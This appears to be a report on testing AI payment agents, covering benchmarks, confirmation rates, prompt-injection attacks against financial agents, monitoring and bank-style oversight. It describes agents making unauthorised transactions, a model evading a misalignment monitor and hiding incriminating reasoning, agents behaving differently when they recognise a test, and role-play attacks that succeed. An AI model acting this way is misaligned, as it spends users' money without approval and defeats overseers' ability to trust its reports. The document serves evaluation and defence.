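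Pai and Xian (2026), in *FraudBench*, use a similar idea to test agents that work for banks. In some of their simulated frauds, the caller fails only one check, for example by asking for a cash-machine limit $10 above the maximum. They also renamed accounts whose labels revealed the answer, such as "acct_mule" (a mule is someone who passes on stolen money). They plan to match the frauds with cases involving legitimate customers but have not yet run those cases, so their first results can't show how often an agent turns away honest people.

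The simulated people need checking too. Pai and Xian did not use Claude Fable 5 to play the fraudster because it often refuses the role, and the agent would then appear to have resisted an attack that never happened. For *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), people reviewed 194 conversations with simulated bank customers and found four in which the customer made a mistake that could have caused even a perfect agent to fail.

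The test should score the agent's actions rather than its writing. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) compares the database at the end of each conversation with the correct result. Many companies instead have a second model read the transcript and judge it, which is easier because nobody has to work out the correct result in advance.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared a judge's verdicts with database scores on 2,160 simulated airline and shop conversations. The judge gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2% of the time, but agreed with the database score only 56.2% of the time. In 11 conversations, the agent made a change that the rules prohibited. The judge passed at least 10 of these, even when it had the written rules, and a stronger judge passed 6. A simple program that compared the agent's changes with the changes it should have made caught all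 11. The sample is small, but a judge that misses nearly every prohibited change is not good enough for testing agents that make payments.

A test that checks only account balances would miss some violations. If the agent pays the correct bill without a required approval, the balances look the same as if it had asked. If it emails the user's social security number to a landlord without permission, no balance changes. The test therefore also has to save and score the approval records and every outgoing message.

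### What to measure

| Measure | What it counts | How a bad agent could get a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation rate | Share of actions needing approval where the agent asked first | Ask about everything |
| Needless-question rate | Share of actions not needing approval where it asked anyway | Never ask |
| Attack success rate | Share of attack attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which it did what the attacker wanted | Refuse to read email |
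| Wrongful disclosure rate | Share of tasks in which it gave someone data they should not have received | Share nothing |
| Task completion rate | Share of tasks that ended with the right result | Ignore the rules |

A provider should report all five from the same version of the agent, since each is easy to improve at the expense of another.

Even when an agent's needless-question rate is low, most of its questions can be needless, because most payments are routine. Suppose 5 of Ana's next 100 payments need approval, and her agent has a confirmation rate of 98% and a needless-question rate of 10%. On average, it will ask about 4.9 of the 5 payments that need approval and 9.5 of the 95 that don't. About two-thirds of its questions will be needless, and she may soon stop reading them.

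The test should also add up the money lost to mistakes. In 1,000 payments, an agent that makes ten $20 mistakes has ten times the error rate of one that makes a single $9,000 mistake, but it loses only $200.

### OpenAI's confirmation rates

OpenAI has published confirmation rates since the first version of Operator, its browsing agent from 2025.

| Model | Report | Financial transactions | General confirmation rate |
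|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (GPT-4o) | May 2025 | Not given | 92% |
| Operator (o3) | May 2025 | 100% | 94% |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 100% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 98% | 93% |

The tests may have changed between reports, so small differences mean little. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported rates of 92% and 94% for the two versions of Operator. Two months later, it reported 90.8% and 92.1% for the same versions. It also said that the ChatGPT agent's 91% was too low, because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test.

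GPT-5.6 Sol asked for confirmation before 98% of financial transactions, while GPT-5.5 asked before all of them. OpenAI does not give the number of cases with these rates. If there were 100, Sol missed two, which could easily be chance. But if 98% is its true rate, Sol would complete one transaction in 50 without the approval it needed. OpenAI also doesn't report with these rates how often the models asked unnecessarily, and an agent that asked about everything would score higher than Sol on this measure.

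### Why a high score on a fixed test can mislead

In the deliberately ambiguous workplace tests described earlier, Sol made unauthorised transactions in 7.4% of cases even with a confirmation policy. An agent can be very good at pausing before an obvious purchase and still not notice when a less obvious action would commit the user to something.

A fixed test covers only the situations its designers thought of, and developers train their next model on whatever the last one got wrong. Eventually the scores are so high that the test no longer distinguishes a good agent from a better one. OpenAI has retired two older prompt-injection tests for this reason. Before dots were released, people who tried to trick them found weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive data and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy and retested some of the same scenarios, and the problems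 went away. The fix worked in those scenarios, but testing whether it works elsewhere would require new ones.

Providers can write new tests after training has finished, as OpenAI did for some of its tests of Astra. They can also replay records of real use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had Sol rewrite the last reply in each, and counted how often the new reply broke its content rules. To check the method, OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5 and compared the estimates with how often that model had actually broken the rules. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2.

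A provider could test payments the same way. It would cut off each record just before a past payment and check whether the new version asks for approval. The records would contain real financial data, so the provider should use only those of people who have agreed. OpenAI used conversations only from users who let it use their data to improve its models.

### How small risks add up

An attack that rarely works can still succeed if the attacker keeps trying. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

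1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each independent attempt has a 0.6% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is 1 − 0.994^15, or about 8.6%. This is close to Astra's 8.5% on the Gray Swan attacks, which allowed 15 attempts. The chance rises to 45% over 100 attempts and 95% over 500. Ana therefore learns little from the rate for a single attempt unless she also knows how often someone can try.

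Real attempts are seldom independent. If an attack always succeeds in 6 of 1,000 scenarios and never in the other 994, the average success rate is still 0.6%, but repeating the attack in the same scenario gains nothing. An attacker who learns from each failure may instead do better than the formula predicts. Testers should therefore measure the success rate of repeated attempts directly instead of calculating it from a single-attempt rate.

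### What no successful attacks can prove

OpenAI tested whether malicious emails could make a dot reveal private information, forward mail or redirect a payment. GPT-Red, its automated attacker, wrote the attacks and had information about the dot's tools and confirmation policy. In the first version of the test, each run gave a dot 500 emails, including 166 attacks. None of the 16,600 attack emails across 100 runs succeeded. In the second version, GPT-Red repeatedly revised one email using the dot's previous responses, and each attempt started with a dot that had not received the earlier versions. None of the 2,638 attempts across 100 chains of revisions succeeded.

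The risk could still be above zero despite these results. By the rule of three, if nothing goes wrong in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. If the rate were 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − 3/n)^n, or about 5%, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. The limit for the dots therefore depends on what counts as one independent trial.

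| Test | Independent trial | Number | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500-email inboxes | One run | 100 | 3% |
| 500-email inboxes | One attack email | 16,600 | 0.018% |
| Revised emails | One chain | 100 | 3% |
| Revised emails | One attempt | 2,638 | 0.11% |

Suppose 3% of users' agents obey almost any malicious email because of how the users set them up, perhaps by telling them never to ask questions. A test with 100 randomly chosen setups would miss all the vulnerable ones about 5% of the time, and putting more attacks in each inbox wouldn't reduce that chance. The much lower limit is correct if every setup is equally resistant and the outcome of each email is independent of the others.

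The 3% limit is the safer one to use. OpenAI's human testers found that attacks on dots typically needed a lot of preparation, plus either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques across several apps. This suggests that the risk varies greatly between setups. OpenAI also says it is still working on known vulnerabilities, so the true rate is not zero. Each of the 2,638 attempts began afresh, which makes them somewhat more independent than the emails in a shared inbox, but each attack revised the one before.

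OpenAI could have learned more from fewer emails by putting one attack in each of 3,000 different inboxes. If none had succeeded, the upper limit on the success rate would have been 0.1%, even counting each inbox as a single trial. Such a limit applies only to attacks like the ones tested, and OpenAI generated all of those with GPT-Red, which it also uses in training.

In another test, OpenAI gave dots misleading notifications that encouraged them to draw false conclusions or act without permission. The dots made no such mistakes in 151 tasks, so their error rate on tasks like these is probably below about 2%.

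### FinVault: attacks on financial agents

General tests of prompt injection rarely include the rules financial firms must follow. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 31 simulated financial workplaces, such as a loan office and an insurance claims desk, based on real regulatory cases. Each has a database the agent can change, and attacks are judged by what happened there, not by the agent's text alone. The workplaces contain 107 weaknesses, such as a way to get a loan approved without the required checks. The test uses eight attack techniques on each weakness, for 856 attacks in total, and also includes 107 legitimate requests.

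The table gives the results for four of the ten models. Its last column applies the formula for repeated attempts to the average success rate.

| Model | Average attack success rate | Weaknesses that at least one technique exploited | Prediction if attacks were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 26.2% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 20.6% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 71.0% | 98% |
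| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86.0% | 99.6% |

For Sonnet, the share of weaknesses an attacker could exploit was nearly three times the average success rate, but less than half what it would have been if the attacks had succeeded independently of one another. The successful attacks evidently clustered on the same weaknesses, so a provider could remove much of the risk by repairing a few of them.

Attackers succeeded more often with a plausible story than with technical tricks. Asking Qwen3-Max to play a role worked 64.5% of the time, compared with 41.1% for hiding the request in coded text. Filters helped little, since the best of three detected 61% of attacks but also flagged 30% of legitimate requests.

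These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. FinVault also tests agents that work for a financial firm and face attackers who talk to them directly as customers, whereas Ana's agent works for her and meets attackers mainly through email and websites.

### FinHarness: are rules in the prompt enough?

*FINHARNESS* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses FinVault to compare written rules with checks on each action. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and always had instructions to comply with financial rules. The researchers then added different protections.

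| Protection | Successful attacks | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance instructions only | 38.3% | 41.1% |
| Eight more rules in the prompt | 28.0% | 38.3% |
| FinHarness | 15.0% | 39.3% |
| FinHarness, with the stronger model checking every call | 8.4% | 37.4% |
| A check adapted from another system, InferAct | 0.9% | 8.4% |

The extra rules stopped some attacks, but more than a quarter still succeeded. FinHarness instead checks each tool call before it runs. Fixed rules score the risk of the request and the call, and a small model reviews them. If the scores of the last five steps add up to more than 1, a stronger model does the review. Either model can block the call or warn the agent.

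Adding up the scores catches attacks that look harmless one step at a time. In one example, a customer wants approval for a 20-million-yuan invoice for "technical consulting", and each step scores only 0.22. The total is 0.88 after four steps and 1.10 after five, so the fifth step goes to the stronger model. The agent then refers the case to a person.

A low attack success rate is not enough. InferAct stopped nearly every attack, but with it the agent approved only 9 of the 107 legitimate requests. Even without added protection, the agent approved fewer than half of them, so this experiment can't show how useful a better agent would be with the same checks. Jia and colleagues also ran each case only once and did not test attackers who knew how FinHarness works. The study is still good evidence against relying on the prompt alone, since every version used the same model and the same cases.

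### Doing the job correctly every time

Ana needs her agent to pay her bills correctly every month, so one correct payment is little evidence that it's reliable enough. If it makes ten payments a month and gets each one right 99% of the time, it has only a 30% chance of getting through a year without a mistake. At 99.9%, the chance is 89%.

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent completes a task in all of k independent attempts. Shi and colleagues applied it to τ-Banking, a simulated bank with 97 customer-service tasks and about 700 documents that contain its rules. The agent has to find the relevant rules, talk to the customer and make the right changes in the database. GPT-5.2 got the best results, completing 25.5% of tasks on a single attempt with one search method and 13.4% on all four attempts with another.

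If the agent had the same 25% chance of success on every task, it would complete only 0.4% of them four times in a row. The actual figure was 13.4%, so the agent was reliable on some tasks and almost always failed others. A provider can let the agent handle only the types of task it completes every time, which the provider could not identify from an average score.

Even when Shi and colleagues gave the models the exact documents they needed instead of making them search, the best score was only 39.7%. Some agents accepted a customer's word without checking it. In one task, the bank's system shows that a disputed payment is still under review, but the customer says the bank has approved all the disputes, and many agents credit the money.

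In a later update, Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, put the best single-attempt score at about 37%. These results predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may do much better. Kundu (2026), in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, describes a Microsoft test that also scores the records an agent leaves and measures whether the agent can succeed twenty times in a row. Even an agent that succeeds on 99% of attempts would fall short of twenty in a row nearly one time in five.

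### How banks test

Banks don't rely on tests before launch alone, because criminals change their methods afterwards.

**Penetration tests.** Since January 2025, EU law has required the financial firms that regulators select to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. An outside company studies how criminals would attack the firm, and testers then try those methods on its live systems without warning most of the staff. The nearest equivalent for agents would be to send false invoices to volunteers' real inboxes and have the payment program block any payment that results. This would test the agent on inboxes that hold years of real email, which an invented inbox can't fully reproduce.

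**Staged limits.** A bank can launch a payment service with low limits and a few customers, then expand it as evidence comes in. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) reports that BNY and DBS, two large banks, use agents for back-office work but restrict their autonomy. For personal agents, the rule of three can help a provider decide when to raise the limit. Suppose the provider accepts an expected loss of five cents per payment. With a $50 limit, it needs to show an error rate below 0.1%, which takes 3,000 payments without an error. Raising the limit to $500 requires a rate below 0.01%, or 30,000 payments without an error.

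Banks score payments as they happen and hold suspicious ones. OpenAI also monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever it uses tools, including in dots. When OpenAI instructed the model to evade this monitoring, it sometimes avoided triggering the highest-level alert, which pages the security team. A stricter monitor that saw everything the model did caught nearly every attempt. Banks can also see patterns that an agent's provider can't. If fifty customers' agents from different providers all pay the same new account one morning, only the bank that holds the account sees all fifty payments, so banks and providers should warn each other about suspicious activity.

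**Incident reporting.** An EU bank must report a major technology incident to its regulator within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must then file a fuller report within 72 hours and a final one within a month. US banks must notify their regulator of a serious incident within 36 hours. By comparison, Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after discovering it. An agent's provider is usually not a bank, so these deadlines may not apply, but the provider of an agent that can empty an account should face similar ones.

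### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave better in a test if it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose it recognises 40% of test cases and always asks for approval in those, but asks only 90% of the time when it thinks the payment is real. It will ask in 94% of test cases overall, so the test will show a 6% rate of missed approvals when the real rate is 10%. An agent may also behave worse in a test, taking more risks with the money because it believes the money is fake.

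OpenAI looks for metagaming in the model's written reasoning, and calls it "oversight gaming" if the model also acts on it in a way that undermines the result. Reading the reasoning reveals only what the model writes down, and OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. So if a model never mentions a test in its reasoning, that is weak evidence that it didn't notice one.

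Tests are better when they are hard for the agent to recognise. Invented inboxes often contain clues, such as companies that don't exist, a history only a few days long, or an account called "acct_mule". Replaying real records and sending false invoices to volunteers both avoid most of these clues. A provider can also compare the agent's test results with its behaviour in real use. If the agent asks before 99% of first payments in the test but only 93% in users' payment logs, the test is too easy or too obvious.

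### Who should do the testing

The provider has to do most of the testing, since only it has access to unreleased versions of the agent and the full records of what they did. But it also chooses the cases, the grader and which results to publish, and it loses sales if the agent does badly. This conflict of interest matters even if everyone is honest, because the choice of grader can change the conclusion, as Im found.

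Outside testers have less access, and some have their own interests. Sierra, for example, sells customer-service agents, and Gray Swan sells security testing. Public benchmarks also become less useful once developers can train on them. Pai and Xian left 43 of their 150 cases out of the reported runs but published those cases too, and they recommend that testers also keep a hidden set.

The EU's rules for banks offer a reasonable compromise. A firm may sometimes use its own testers but must bring in outside ones at least every third time, and the largest banks must always use outside testers. Research on likely threats must come from outside the firm, and a public authority oversees the process.

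For personal agents, the provider could test every version, and an independent body could keep a secret set of paired cases and run them before any increase in spending limits. The independent body should publish the number of cases along with the rates, so readers can work out how much a perfect score proves. Banks should contribute data on disputed payments, because they learn of losses that neither the provider nor the tester sees.
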